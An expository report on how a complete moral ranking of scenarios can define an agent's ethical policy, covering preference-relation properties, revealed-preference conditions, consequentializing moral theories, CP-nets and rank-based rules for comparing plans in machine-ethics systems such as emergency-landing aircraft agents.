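# Ranking scenarios completely to describe an agent's ethical policy, and what completeness demands of ethical preferences

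## What a complete order over scenarios is

A complete order over scenarios is a ranking from morally best to morally worst in which, for every pair of scenarios, either one is better or the two tie. A scenario describes how things go if an agent takes a given action, in as much detail as the ranking uses. The agent may be a person, a committee or a machine. An agent with such a ranking also has a rule of conduct, which is to choose, from the available actions, one whose scenario ranks highest.

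Most work on the logic of preference assumes completeness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes, and economists especially rely on it. But everyday rankings are often incomplete, and philosophers disagree about whether a moral ranking has to be complete.

### Three scenarios in a table

A lifeboat coxswain has two calls to answer and only one boat. Four people from a wrecked yacht are clinging to rocks to the north, and an empty fishing boat, its owner's entire livelihood, is drifting onto a reef to the south. She can go north, go south or stay in harbour, and she knows what will happen in each case.

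- Scenario A (go north): the four people come ashore unhurt, and the fishing boat sinks.
- Scenario B (go south): the crew tows the fishing boat in, and the four people spend the night on the rocks and survive with injuries.
- Scenario C (stay in harbour): the four people spend the same night with the same injuries, and the fishing boat sinks.

Suppose an agent ranks scenario A above B and B above C. Writing out her full ranking means stating, for every pair of scenarios and in both directions, whether she judges one morally at least as good as the other.

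| Is the row at least as good as the column? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (go north) | yes | yes | yes |
| B (go south) | no | yes | yes |
| C (stay in harbour) | no | no | yes |

The set of pairs with a "yes" is a preference relation, and it is an ethical preference relation because "good" here means morally good. A scenario with a "yes" in every column of its row is a best option, meaning it is at least as good as every other available scenario. A is the only such scenario, so the coxswain goes north.

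The table requires only one relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. Strict preference (≻, "better than") and the tie (∼, which economists call indifference) both follow from it. A ≻ B means that A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, and A ∼ B means that both hold.

| A ≽ B? | B ≽ A? | How A and B stand |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | A is strictly preferred to B (A ≻ B) |
| no | yes | B is strictly preferred to A (B ≻ A) |
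| yes | yes | A and B tie (A ∼ B) |
| no | no | there is a gap between A and B |

Philosophers also call a gap incomparability.

### The properties of an order

A relation is reflexive if every scenario is at least as good as itself, so every cell on the diagonal holds a "yes". It is complete if, for any two scenarios X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both), so at least one of any two cells facing each other across the diagonal holds a "yes". It is transitive if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z imply X ≽ Z. It is acyclic if no chain of strict preferences leads back to its start, as X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X would.

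The coxswain's table has all four properties. A complete order is a relation that is complete and transitive, with ties allowed. These two properties imply the other two. Completeness implies reflexivity because it also covers comparing a scenario with itself. Transitivity rules out cycles because if X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z and Z ≻ X, then the last two give Y ≽ X, which contradicts the first. A partial order is a transitive relation that may leave some pairs unranked.

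Changing one entry at a time shows how each property fails. If the middle entry of the diagonal is "no", B is not at least as good as itself. Reflexivity then fails, and therefore so does completeness. Nobody holds such a view, and in practice a "no" there is a mistake in filling in the table.

If the entry for A against B in the original table changes from "yes" to "no", neither scenario is at least as good as the other, so the relation is no longer complete. It is still transitive, because A and B both remain above C and there is no other chain to check. The result is a partial order. No row in its table is full, so the coxswain has no best option.

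If the original table is changed only by putting a "yes" for C against A, going north (A) and staying in harbour (C) tie, although A ≻ B and B ≻ C. The relation is complete because the table compares every pair, but it isn't transitive. C ≽ A and A ≽ B together require C ≽ B, and the table has a "no" in that cell. There is no strict cycle, and she can still choose among the three because A is at least as good as every option. But whether she may choose C over A depends on whether B is available. If north and harbour are her only options, she may take either. Once she can also go south, she may still go north but may no longer stay in harbour, because she prefers B to C.

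If we also change the entry for A against C to "no", that tie becomes a strict preference for C. Now A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, so the relation is no longer acyclic either. It is still complete, but every row contains a "no", so whatever the coxswain does, another option ranks higher. Completeness alone therefore does not guarantee that an agent has a best option.

With a "yes" fixed in each diagonal cell, there are 64 ways to fill the remaining six cells. Only 29 are transitive, and only 13 are both transitive and complete. Someone who answers the six questions separately can therefore easily end up with answers that don't form an order.

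The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows a common usage in which a "partial order" and a "complete ordering" both exclude ties between different scenarios. This report uses "complete order" for what the encyclopedia calls a "total preorder" or "weak ordering", which allows ties.

### Why a tie is not a gap

In both a tie and a gap, the agent strictly prefers neither scenario, and an onlooker who sees the agent pick one cannot tell which case it was. The difference becomes visible when the two scenarios are compared with a third.

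One of the Encyclopedia's examples is a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids of Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Suppose the two tie. A scenario in which a single block of the pyramids survives is slightly better than their total destruction, so by transitivity it must also be strictly better than the extinction of the panda. A person who finds that absurd does not regard the original two scenarios as tied. If there is a gap between them instead, neither is at least as good as the other, so transitivity does not imply that the scenario with the surviving block is better than the extinction of the panda.

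The coxswain's table shows the same contrast between ties and gaps. If we add a "yes" for B against A to the original table, A and B tie, and their rows and columns become identical. A and B then compare the same way with C, as any two tied scenarios in a complete order do with any third. Two scenarios with a gap between them need not compare the same way with a third.

An apparent gap in a ranking can have several causes. The Encyclopedia distinguishes gaps that further thought or information would close in exactly one way, gaps that could be closed in several ways, and gaps that nothing will close because the advantages on each side cannot be compared on a common basis. The dispute about completeness is mainly about whether ethics contains any gaps of the last kind.

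Software can lose the distinction between options that are equally good and options that can't be compared, without anyone deciding to drop it. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a robot that steps in when a person walks towards danger and that compares its possible tasks by Asimov's laws of robotics. To check the program, the researchers fed it every combination of comparisons between tasks. For each law and each pair of tasks, there were three possible inputs: one task is preferable, the other is, or the two are equally good or bad. This format has no input for a pair that the designers could not compare, so such a pair would enter the system as a tie.

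### From an order to a policy

A policy is a rule that gives what the agent does, or may do, in each situation. If a situation is simply a set of available actions, each leading to one scenario, then an order over scenarios yields a policy at once. For each set S of available scenarios, the agent may bring about any member of

C(S) = {X in S : X ≽ Y for every Y in S}.

Economists call C a choice function, provided that it always returns at least one member of any non-empty S.

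The coxswain has seven possible menus. Three contain a single scenario, so they leave nothing to decide. She chooses A from {A, B, C}, {A, B} and {A, C}, and B from {B, C}. If fog closes the northern channel, she can read off her ranking that she goes south, without thinking through the ethics again. When several scenarios tie at the top, C(S) contains all of them, and she may choose any one, even by tossing a coin, because they are morally equal.

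A single decision needs much less than a complete order. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a person choosing among five objects who knows she prefers one to all the others, so she has no reason to rank the remaining four. Completeness matters when the ranking has to work for every set of options that might come up, because any two scenarios could be the only ones available.

An agent can also use a weaker standard and choose a maximal option, which is one to which no available option is strictly preferred. In a complete relation the maximal options and the best options are the same, because if Y is not strictly preferred to X, then X must be at least as good as Y. If A and B are the only options and the relation does not rank them against each other, both are maximal and neither is best. An agent looking for a best option would then find none, but it could choose either A or B if it accepted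 a maximal one.

A utility function can also represent the order by giving each scenario a number, with higher numbers for better scenarios. The numbers for A, B and C could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1. When each option is certain to lead to a particular scenario, only the order of the numbers matters, not the distances between them.

### Ranking scenarios, ranking principles and sorting actions

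In work on ethical decision-making, "ranking" can mean several different things. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) includes a clear case of ranking scenarios, a 2015 design by Armstrong in which the agent takes the action that will lead to the world with the highest utility.

The survey also covers systems that rank principles. Dennis and Fisher's "ethical policy", a term from their 2016 work with Slavkovik and Webster, is a finite list of principles, totally ordered by how bad it is to violate each. For an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing, the gravest violation is harming people, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. This order is complete over the four principles, but ranking landings requires a further rule for comparing plans by their violations. Dennis and Fisher favour plans that violate the fewest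 principles, in number and in gravity. *Formal Raising* (2026) has a more explicit rule, which compares two actions by the number of violations at the highest priority level where they differ. Even with such a rule, the four principles may be too coarse to separate landings that an order over scenarios can rank. For example, landing on an empty public road and landing in a field under power lines both violate only the principle about property, although the field may also have other aircraft on the ground.

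Ordering scenarios also differs from sorting actions into permitted and forbidden. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) counts an action as permissible if every way events could develop after it is acceptable. This test can pass several actions without indicating which to take, or it can pass none. If none pass, the paper ranks the actions by their total probability of an acceptable course of events and permits the one ranked highest. A complete order always puts something at the top, however bad the options, but it doesn't separate right from wrong. The coxswain's table, for example, doesn't show whether staying in harbour would be forbidden or only less good.

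The two approaches can also give different verdicts on the same facts. Dennis and Fisher built a model of a smart home that has to get people out of a fire at night. Having the lights on counts −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe counts +10. They judged actions by the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other conditions, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The lights were a slightly bad consequence and the means of escape, so the evacuation was impermissible under the principle. Ranking the scenarios by the sum of the same numbers puts the evacuation with the lights on first, at 9, with nothing else above 0.

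### Where the idea comes from

The study of how preferences relate to one another goes back to Aristotle's *Topics*, but its modern form dates from the twentieth century. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived a numerical measure of utility from axioms that began with a complete ordering: for any two alternatives, either one is preferable or they are equal, and preference is transitive. They conceded that one may doubt whether a person can always decide between two alternatives. A few years later Kenneth Arrow applied the idea to groups. He asked which procedures for combining many people's rankings meet certain reasonable demands. One demand is that the result is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* puts it, "always an ordering of the alternatives, never a cycle". Arrow's alternatives were whole states of society, which are similar to scenarios.

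Logicians developed a similar idea in preference logic. Sören Halldén in 1957 and Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963 proposed the first complete systems, and later work, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), defines preference relations over possible worlds.

Researchers in machine ethics, the study of ethical reasoning by computers, began using these tools in the 2000s. In 2006 James Moor distinguished machines whose design keeps them within ethical bounds from explicitly ethical machines, which work out right and wrong when making a decision. An explicitly ethical machine needs some representation of what is better than what. In 2014 Anderson and Anderson presented GenEth, a program that uses the judgements of professional ethicists to learn how to compare two options. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018),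 researchers later connected GenEth to a simulator for Nao robots, where it chose among six actions, including recharging, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer.

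## Deciding what a scenario includes and whether an order can describe the policy

The coxswain's scenarios A, B and C record who gets hurt and whether the fishing boat survives. Suppose she had promised the boat's owner that she would come if he ever called. Going north would then break that promise, but scenario A doesn't include it. An order has to rank two actions equally if their scenarios have the same description, so anyone who builds an order must first decide what the descriptions include.

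### Which features to record

Each row of this table gives two cases that end the same way for the people and the boats but that many people would judge differently.

| Feature beyond the outcome | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| The act | The fishing boat sinks because the coxswain stayed ashore | It sinks because she rammed it |
| The agent | The coxswain breaks her own promise | A colleague breaks his |
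| The history | The owner ignored a gale warning | Nobody warned him |
| The rejected alternatives | She stays in harbour with both channels open | She stays in harbour because fog has closed both |

An order over bare outcomes ranks the two cases in each row equally. Utilitarians tend to accept this, because for them only the pleasure and pain that an act causes matter. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that philosophers now usually take an act's outcome to include everything that would be the case if the agent performed it. That includes whether the act keeps a promise, what the agent's motive was and whether someone receives compensation for a past injustice.

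Every additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of scenarios. With n such features there are 2ⁿ scenarios and 2ⁿ(2ⁿ − 1)/2 pairs, so ten features give 1,024 scenarios and 523,776 pairs. A person who judged one pair every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 182 days. If she assumes her judgements are transitive, a standard sorting method reduces the work to at most 9,217 comparisons, or about 26 hours. Twenty features give more than a million scenarios, and the same method can take almost 20 million comparisons.

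In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) conclude that asking someone directly for a whole ranking is usually infeasible, so they build the ranking from rules instead. In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) expect the same to hold for ethics, because ethical principles also rank possible decisions by priority.

### Rules that hold other things equal

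The conditional preference network (CP-net) is a common format for such rules. Each rule ranks the values of one feature, other things equal. For example, the rule "red wine is better than white if there is meat" ranks two meals only if both contain meat and are identical except for the wine.

The coxswain's case has two features, which allow four scenarios. Scenario D would require a second lifeboat.

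| | Fishing boat survives | Fishing boat sinks |
|---|---|---|
| People come ashore tonight | D | A |
| People spend the night on the rocks | B | C |

Suppose the first rule is that it is better for the people to come ashore tonight, other things equal. This gives D ≻ B and A ≻ C. The second rule is that it is better for the fishing boat to survive, other things equal, which gives D ≻ A and B ≻ C. By transitivity, D ≻ C. The rules therefore rank every pair except A and B, which differ in both features. With only one lifeboat, the coxswain can't achieve D and has to choose between A and B. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, rules of this kind imply nothing about trade-offs between features. Weights on the two features would determine how A and B compare, but choosing the weights requires a further moral judgement.

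Sometimes a conditional rule closes a gap without weights. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) applies CP-nets to duties that arise only once someone has broken another duty. For example, a doctor ought to keep an appointment. If she misses it she ought to apologise, and if she keeps it an apology would be out of place. These three rules produce a complete order:

kept, no apology ≻ kept, apology ≻ missed, apology ≻ missed, no apology

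The rules about apologising give the first and last steps. The rule about appointments, with the apology held fixed, gives the middle step. Every kept appointment ranks above every missed one, although nobody stated that appointments matter more than apologies. Boutilier and colleagues found the same effect, to their surprise, in an example about soup and wine. If the ranking of one feature depends on a second feature, the second automatically takes priority. A designer who adds a dependency should check that this priority is also right.

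Ties can make the rules inconsistent. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and one dose of an anti-rejection drug for two equally needy patients, Ann and Ben. Its rules are that it doesn't matter who gets the kidney, other things equal, and that the drug should go to whoever gets the kidney. Ann getting both is better than Ann getting the kidney and Ben the drug, by the second rule. Ann getting the kidney and Ben the drug ties with Ben getting both, by the first rule, since Ben gets the drug either way. Ben getting both is better than Ben getting the kidney and Ann the drug, which in turn ties with Ann getting both. Ann getting both would then have to be better than itself, so no order satisfies the rules. The first rule is mistaken because who gets the kidney matters once it is settled who gets the drug.

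Even consistent rules can be hard to use. If no feature depends on itself through a chain of other features, a program can find the best scenario quickly by giving each feature its best value in turn, starting with those that depend on nothing. Comparing two scenarios is much harder. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) describes that problem as NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of features grows. This worries Loreggia and colleagues because an agent with only moments to choose between two catastrophic options needs to make this comparison.

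They also note that CP-nets cannot express every ordering, and they discuss soft constraints as an alternative that can express any partial order. A soft constraint gives a value to each combination of features, and a rule then combines these values. Adding up penalties suits utilitarianism, while taking the lowest value means the worst violation determines the result.

### Judgements about when to break a rule

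A CP-net has no separate place for the circumstances of a decision or for an estimate of its effects. *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024) adds both in a SEP-net (for scenarios, evaluation and preferences). Scenario variables describe only the situation, such as where a queue is and why someone wants to jump it. Nobody ranks these variables, because the decision-maker doesn't control them. Evaluation variables hold estimates, such as how much worse off the last person in the queue would be. Preference variables hold what the agent does rank, which in this study is whether jumping the queue is acceptable.

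The data came from an online experiment in 2020 with 407 participants, of whom 301 passed an attention check. Each participant read about people who wanted to jump the queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check. There were 25 cases in all. In one, a customer who had dropped his soup spoon wanted a new one, and in another a diabetic urgently needed sugar. Participants judged, yes or no, whether jumping the queue was acceptable. They also rated how it would affect the others in the queue, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

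*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the share of participants who said yes to queue-jumping varied by degrees from case to case. If people had just applied the rule "no queue-jumping", they would all have said no to every case. If they had made an exception for anyone who didn't want the main service, such as the man with the spoon, the answers would have split cleanly into two groups. Of all the ratings, the one about everyone doing the same correlated most strongly with the verdict. The benefit to the queue-jumper had no detectable effect in the later analysis.

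The researchers then used SEP-nets to predict each person's verdict from the situation and that person's own ratings. The better of two versions was right 78.7% of the time. XGBoost, a general-purpose method, matched that accuracy to four decimal places without tuning, although Awad and colleagues present their result as better than standard machine learning. The data therefore support the idea that people weigh effects when they make exceptions, but they don't show that a SEP-net predicts verdicts better than a good general method. They also show only what people think is acceptable, not what is right, a limit stated in the 2022 version.

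A SEP-net is designed to rank two outcomes only if they belong to the same situation, so it leaves out most comparisons. The queue data therefore yield a separate two-item ranking, "acceptable" against "not acceptable", for each case. That is enough to judge one request at a time, but a machine that had to decide whether to serve the diabetic or the man with the spoon first would need a further preference variable for that choice.

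### When an order can describe a policy

A designer may also start from a policy, such as a code of practice or a record of someone's choices, and look for an order that would produce it. As before, C(S) is the set of options that the policy permits from a menu S. Three conditions compare what a policy permits from different menus. The economist Amartya Sen named the first two.

- Condition alpha: an option that is permissible in a large menu stays permissible in any smaller menu that contains it. If x ∈ C(T) and x ∈ S ⊆ T, then x ∈ C(S).
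- Condition beta: if two options are both permissible in a small menu, then in any larger menu either both are permissible or neither is. If x, y ∈ C(S) and S ⊆ T, then x ∈ C(T) exactly when y ∈ C(T).
- The weak axiom of revealed preference: if x is permissible in some menu that contains y, then x is permissible in every menu that contains x and in which y is permissible. If x ∈ C(S), y ∈ S, y ∈ C(T) and x ∈ T, then x ∈ C(T).

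Alpha and beta together are equivalent to the weak axiom. In 1959 Kenneth Arrow proved that if a policy covers every finite menu and always permits at least one option, then some complete order yields the policy if and only if the policy satisfies the weak axiom.

The proof constructs the order from the two-option menus. Let x ≽ y mean that x is permissible in {x, y}. This relation is complete because the policy permits something from every pair. To show that it is transitive, suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z, and consider the menu {x, y, z}. If z is permissible there, the weak axiom makes y permissible too, and if y is permissible, it makes x permissible. Since the policy must permit at least one of the three, it permits x. The policy must also permit something in {x, z}. If it permits z, the axiom makes x permissible too, because x is permissible in {x, y, z}. Hence x ≽ z. Similar steps show that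 the policy permits exactly the best options in every menu.

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives an example in which alpha fails. A diner chooses apple pie when the alternative is brownies, but chooses brownies when he learns there is also crème caramel. Alpha requires brownies to be permissible in the smaller menu too. No order fits both choices, because the first puts pie above brownies and the second puts brownies above pie.

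Beta can fail while alpha holds. Suppose the coxswain cannot rank A against B and may choose any maximal option, so both are permissible. She then learns of a third option, B⁺, which is B plus recovering the owner's nets on the way south. B⁺ is better than B, but she cannot rank it against A either. From the menu {A, B, B⁺} she may choose A or B⁺ but not B. If A and B had tied, adding an option could not have made only one of them impermissible. A failure of beta can therefore reveal a gap from choices alone, provided that the right third option is available.

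*Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) gives a case that violates the weak axiom. A satisficing theory, which asks only for a good enough result, permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of every alternative.

| Menu | Total well-being | Permissible |
|---|---|---|
| w1, w2, w3 | 100, 80, 120 | w1 and w3 |
| w1, w2, w4 | 100, 80, 60 | w1 and w2 |

In the second menu, w2 is permissible although w1 is available. Because w1 is permissible in the first menu, the axiom requires w2 to be permissible there too, but w2 falls short of the threshold of 96. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, keeps an underlying preference by assuming that the satisficer doesn't fully perceive it. He shows this is equivalent to weakening the condition on how choices carry over to smaller menus.

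### The last apple

Sen doubted that such violations always indicate a fault. In his example, a polite guest takes nothing from a fruit bowl with one apple left, but takes an apple if two are left. Taking a particular apple is then permissible in the larger menu but not in the smaller one, which violates alpha, yet her behaviour makes sense. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's goals, values or norms.

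An order can describe the guest's choices if the scenarios include what she leaves behind. She ranks "take an apple and leave one" above "take nothing", and "take nothing" above "take the last apple". Whether the bowl holds two apples or one, she chooses the best available scenario. The top and bottom scenarios are never available together, so no single choice shows how she ranks them. They are comparable only because "take nothing" counts as the same scenario with either bowl.

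This repair also works for the diner if "brownies when there is crème caramel" and "brownies when there is none" count as different scenarios. It works for any policy if each option on each menu counts as a separate scenario. Assigning 1 to the permissible scenarios and 0 to the rest then gives a complete order that reproduces the policy exactly, however erratic it is. With the coxswain's three actions and seven menus, this turns 3 scenarios into 12. No scenario appears on two menus, so the weak axiom places no constraint on the policy, and the order doesn't determine what is permissible on a menu the policy doesn't already cover.

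The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). If any difference at all can make two outcomes distinct, conditions such as transitivity no longer rule anything out. His solution was to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness may justify treating the last apple as a different outcome from one of two apples, but it's hard to see how the presence of an unwanted crème caramel makes the brownies a different outcome. Whether a policy fits an order therefore depends partly on a substantive judgement about which differences matter, much as Sen argued. A designer who wants the weak axiom to be a real test should fix the list of relevant features before looking at the choices.

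### Recasting moral theories as rankings

Many moral theories give rules for action without ranking outcomes. To "consequentialize" such a theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes the same acts right and wrong. In 1993 James Dreier described the basic method of building the morally relevant features of an action, according to the theory, into its consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, the broken promise outweighs everything else, as in a lexicographic ranking. In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) Douglas Portmore argued that this is possible for any plausible theory.

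The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the method to the view that God wants people to obey the Ten Commandments. Any outcome in which the agent breaks no commandment outranks any in which the agent breaks at least one. This order has only two levels, but it forbids lying and murder just as the original view does. However, lying is now wrong because of the outcome's rank rather than because of what God wants.

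Other theories need a separate ranking for each agent. Most people think Abe should not break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. A neutral ranking would favour one broken promise over two, but Abe's own ranking can put keeping his word first, because he has a special responsibility for his own promises.

Some theories let people choose between helping themselves and helping others, and philosophers have used two rankings at once to describe them. Suppose you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild one. Taking the aspirin is better overall, and giving it away is better for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which an act is wrong only if some alternative beats it on both rankings, so you may do either. But no single complete order yields this policy. If a second stranger arrives with a moderate headache, giving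 that person the aspirin beats giving it to the first stranger on both rankings. You may still take it yourself but may no longer give it to the first stranger, which violates beta.

Brown argues that the method has limits. He treats a moral theory as a function that takes an agent and a finite menu of possible worlds and returns the worlds the agent may bring about. The theory is consequentialist if exactly one complete order over worlds yields all its verdicts. He proves that this holds exactly when the theory meets three conditions.

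- Agent neutrality: the same options are permissible for any two agents who face the same menu.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one option in every menu is permissible.
- Dominance: if x is permissible and y is wrong in some menu, then y is wrong in every menu that contains x.

Dominance restates the weak axiom, so Brown's result is Arrow's theorem with the added requirement that all agents share one order. A theory like the one about Abe fails agent neutrality. Brown considers ranking pairs of a world and a person instead, but then many different orders fit the theory equally well, because it never matters how Abe's outcomes rank against Bert's. This is an objection to the idea of a single good that everyone should maximise, but it doesn't prevent an order from describing one agent's policy.

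Satisficing theories fail dominance, as the table of w1 to w4 shows. A defender of the method could again add the rejected alternatives to the description of each world, but then no world would appear on two menus, and dominance would exclude nothing. Brown concedes that agent neutrality would similarly have no force if no two people could choose between the same worlds. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* turns this into a general objection, with Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics as its examples. A ranking that omits features that matter in these theories gives verdicts that differ from theirs, and one that includes them all is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism.

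Moral dilemmas are the hardest case for a complete order. Suppose a theory absolutely forbids both leaving people in danger at sea and breaking a promise. The coxswain who promised to help the fishing boat then acts wrongly whatever she does, so C(S) is empty. An incomplete order could reproduce this verdict if only best options were permissible, since a menu with incomparable options may have no best one. Brown rejects this approach. He argues that an option only has to be unsurpassed to be among the best, and every finite menu contains an unsurpassed option. For example, if he promises to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes her to Salisbury Cathedral, she can't complain merely because it is not comparable with Stonehenge. *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* (2020) examines several other strategies and finds that each either produces dilemmas where intuitively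 there are none or relies on unsupported assumptions. A designer who uses a complete order but believes the coxswain's dilemma is real has to record separately that every option is wrong.

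## Building the order from ranked principles

Ranking a handful of moral principles takes much less work than ranking thousands of scenarios. But the designer also needs a rule for comparing scenarios by their violations of those principles. Depending on that rule, the same list of principles can produce a complete order, an order with gaps, or a cycle.

### Comparing plans by their violations

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built a software agent that uses ranked principles to choose between plans. Dennis and Fisher restate the paper's two main definitions.

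- A principle Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause φ to be false or to allow it to be false.
- An ethical policy is a pair ⟨E, ≥⟩, in which E is a finite set of principles and ≥ ranks all of them. Eφ₁ ≥ Eφ₂ means that violating φ₁ is no worse than violating φ₂, and two principles may share a rank.

Every policy also includes a dummy principle that no plan can violate. Any real violation ranks below this principle, so a plan with no violations is always better than a plan with some.

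The agent consults the policy only when it needs a new plan. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes how this works in a prototype for uncrewed aircraft. The agent normally follows plans that already comply with the rules of the air. If it runs out of plans, or its plan isn't working, it asks a separate route planner for new ones. The planner lists the principles that each plan might violate in the current phase of flight. For example, moving ten metres to the left may hurt someone if the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The agent then compares the plans and carries out the best one.

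To make the comparison, the agent gives each principle a whole number, with a higher number for a graver violation. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of principles that plans p₁ and p₂ violate. Then p₁ is more ethical than p₂ if at least one of these conditions holds:

- S₂ contains a principle with a higher number than every principle in S₁.
- S₁ contains fewer principles of some rank i than S₂ does, and for each principle in S₁ with a rank above i, there is exactly one in S₂ with the same rank.

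If neither plan is more ethical than the other, they tie. (The paper prints S₂ in both places in the first condition. No pair of plans could satisfy that, so the second must be a misprint for S₁.)

If "exactly one" means that the principles pair off, the rule compares the number of violations in each plan rank by rank, starting with the gravest. At the first rank where the counts differ, the plan with fewer violations is better. This is a lexicographic comparison of two lists of numbers, so the resulting order over plans is always complete and transitive.

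In one of the paper's examples, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. The principles are not to damage the aircraft itself (rank 1), not to hit airport equipment (rank 2), not to hit people (rank 3) and not to hit a manned aircraft (rank 4).

| Route | What it risks | Violations at ranks 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | damaging itself and the runway lights | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
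| Turn right | damaging itself and hitting a member of staff | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Go straight on | hitting a manned aircraft | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

The agent turns left. Going straight on would violate only one principle instead of two, but the rule considers gravity before number.

The paper's program listing for this example numbers the principles in reverse, from 4 for damage to the aircraft itself down to 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. An agent that applied the written rule to those numbers would drive straight into the manned aircraft. Anyone who writes such a policy should therefore state which end of the scale is worse.

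### The emergency landing

In the 2016 landing scenario, the aircraft has four possible landing sites. Its principles are to protect people, animals, the aircraft itself and property, in that order of importance.

| Site | Principle violated | Violations, gravest first | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field | none | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1st |
| Empty public road | property | 0, 0, 0, 1 | joint 2nd |
| Field with overhead power lines | property | 0, 0, 0, 1 | joint 2nd |
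| Field with people in it | people | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4th |

The order is therefore

empty field ≻ road ∼ field with power lines ≻ field with people.

Since each rank contains only one principle, each list of violations can also serve as a binary number. A landing then gets a penalty of 8 if it harms people, plus 4 if it harms animals, 2 if it damages the aircraft and 1 if it damages property. The field with people has a penalty of 8 and the road has a penalty of 1. Even a landing that violated all three lower principles would have a penalty of only 7. These penalties give a utility function for the order, with lower penalties meaning higher utility.

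The road and the field with power lines tie, so a small change to either breaks the tie. If landing on the road would also scratch the aircraft, its cost rises to 3, and the agent must choose the field. A designer who merely found the two sites hard to compare might not want a scratch to decide where the aircraft lands.

Ties of this kind are common because the agent records only whether a plan violates a principle, not how badly. A field with a hundred people therefore ties with a field with one person. The rule gives a complete order partly because it treats unlike scenarios as equal.

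### A cycle from principles of equal rank

Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of slides, describes the comparison differently. One plan is worse than another if any of the following is true:

- It violates a principle and the other plan violates none.
- The gravest principle that only it violates is graver than the gravest that only the other plan violates.
- Those two principles are equally grave, but it violates more principles than the other plan does.

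If every principle has its own rank, this rule gives the same results as counting from the top. But the definition of a policy allows principles to share a rank, and when they do, the rule can produce a cycle. Suppose a policy has two equally grave principles, a and b, one middling principle, m, and three equally minor ones, n₁, n₂ and n₃.

| Plan | Principles violated |
|---|---|
| X | a, m |
| Y | b, n₁, n₂ |
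| Z | a, n₁, n₂, n₃ |

X and Z both violate a. X also violates m, which is graver than anything that only Z violates, so Z ≻ X. The gravest principles on which X and Y differ are a and b, which are equally grave, and X violates fewer principles overall, so X ≻ Y. Y ≻ Z for the same reason, since Y violates three principles and Z violates four. The three plans form a cycle, Z ≻ X ≻ Y ≻ Z, so an agent that can choose any of the three has no best option.

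Counting rank by rank avoids this. The plans tie on grave violations, with one each. Only X has a middling violation, so it comes last. Y has fewer minor violations than Z, so the order is Y ≻ Z ≻ X. The two rules differ only in whether the final count covers one rank or all of them, a difference that would be easy to overlook in a program.

### Comparing sets of values or counting them

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) compares plans by the values they satisfy. The designer sorts the values into priority levels, and the agent goes down the levels until it finds one where the plans differ. The paper defines two ways to make this comparison.

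- Inclusion: at the first level where the two plans satisfy different sets of values, a plan is better if it satisfies everything that the other does and something more.
- Counting: at the first level where the two plans satisfy different numbers of values, the plan that satisfies more is better.

Suppose a care robot has three values on the same level: protecting patients' privacy, letting other patients sleep and being on time. Plan X satisfies the first two and plan Y only the third. Inclusion leaves the plans unranked, because neither satisfies every value the other does. Counting the satisfied values ranks X above Y, by two to one. If X protected privacy but woke the other patients, inclusion would still leave the plans unranked, while counting would give a tie.

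Counting can compare any two plans. Satisfying more of the values on a level means violating fewer of them, so this is the same rule as the rank-by-rank count for the aircraft. It assumes that every value on a level matters equally, and its results depend on how the designer divides the values. If she replaced "be on time" with "leave on time", "arrive on time" and "return on time", a punctual plan Y would satisfy three values and rank above X, although neither plan has changed.

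Inclusion doesn't need this assumption. It also gives a complete order if each level contains a single value, because at each level either one plan satisfies the value and the other doesn't, or the plans are equal. Both rules need the levels. Grandi and colleagues imagine an agent that can either avoid killing humans or avoid leaving a door open, but not both. If the two values are on one level, inclusion doesn't rank the two plans and counting ranks them equally, so neither rule stops the agent from choosing to shut the door and kill humans.

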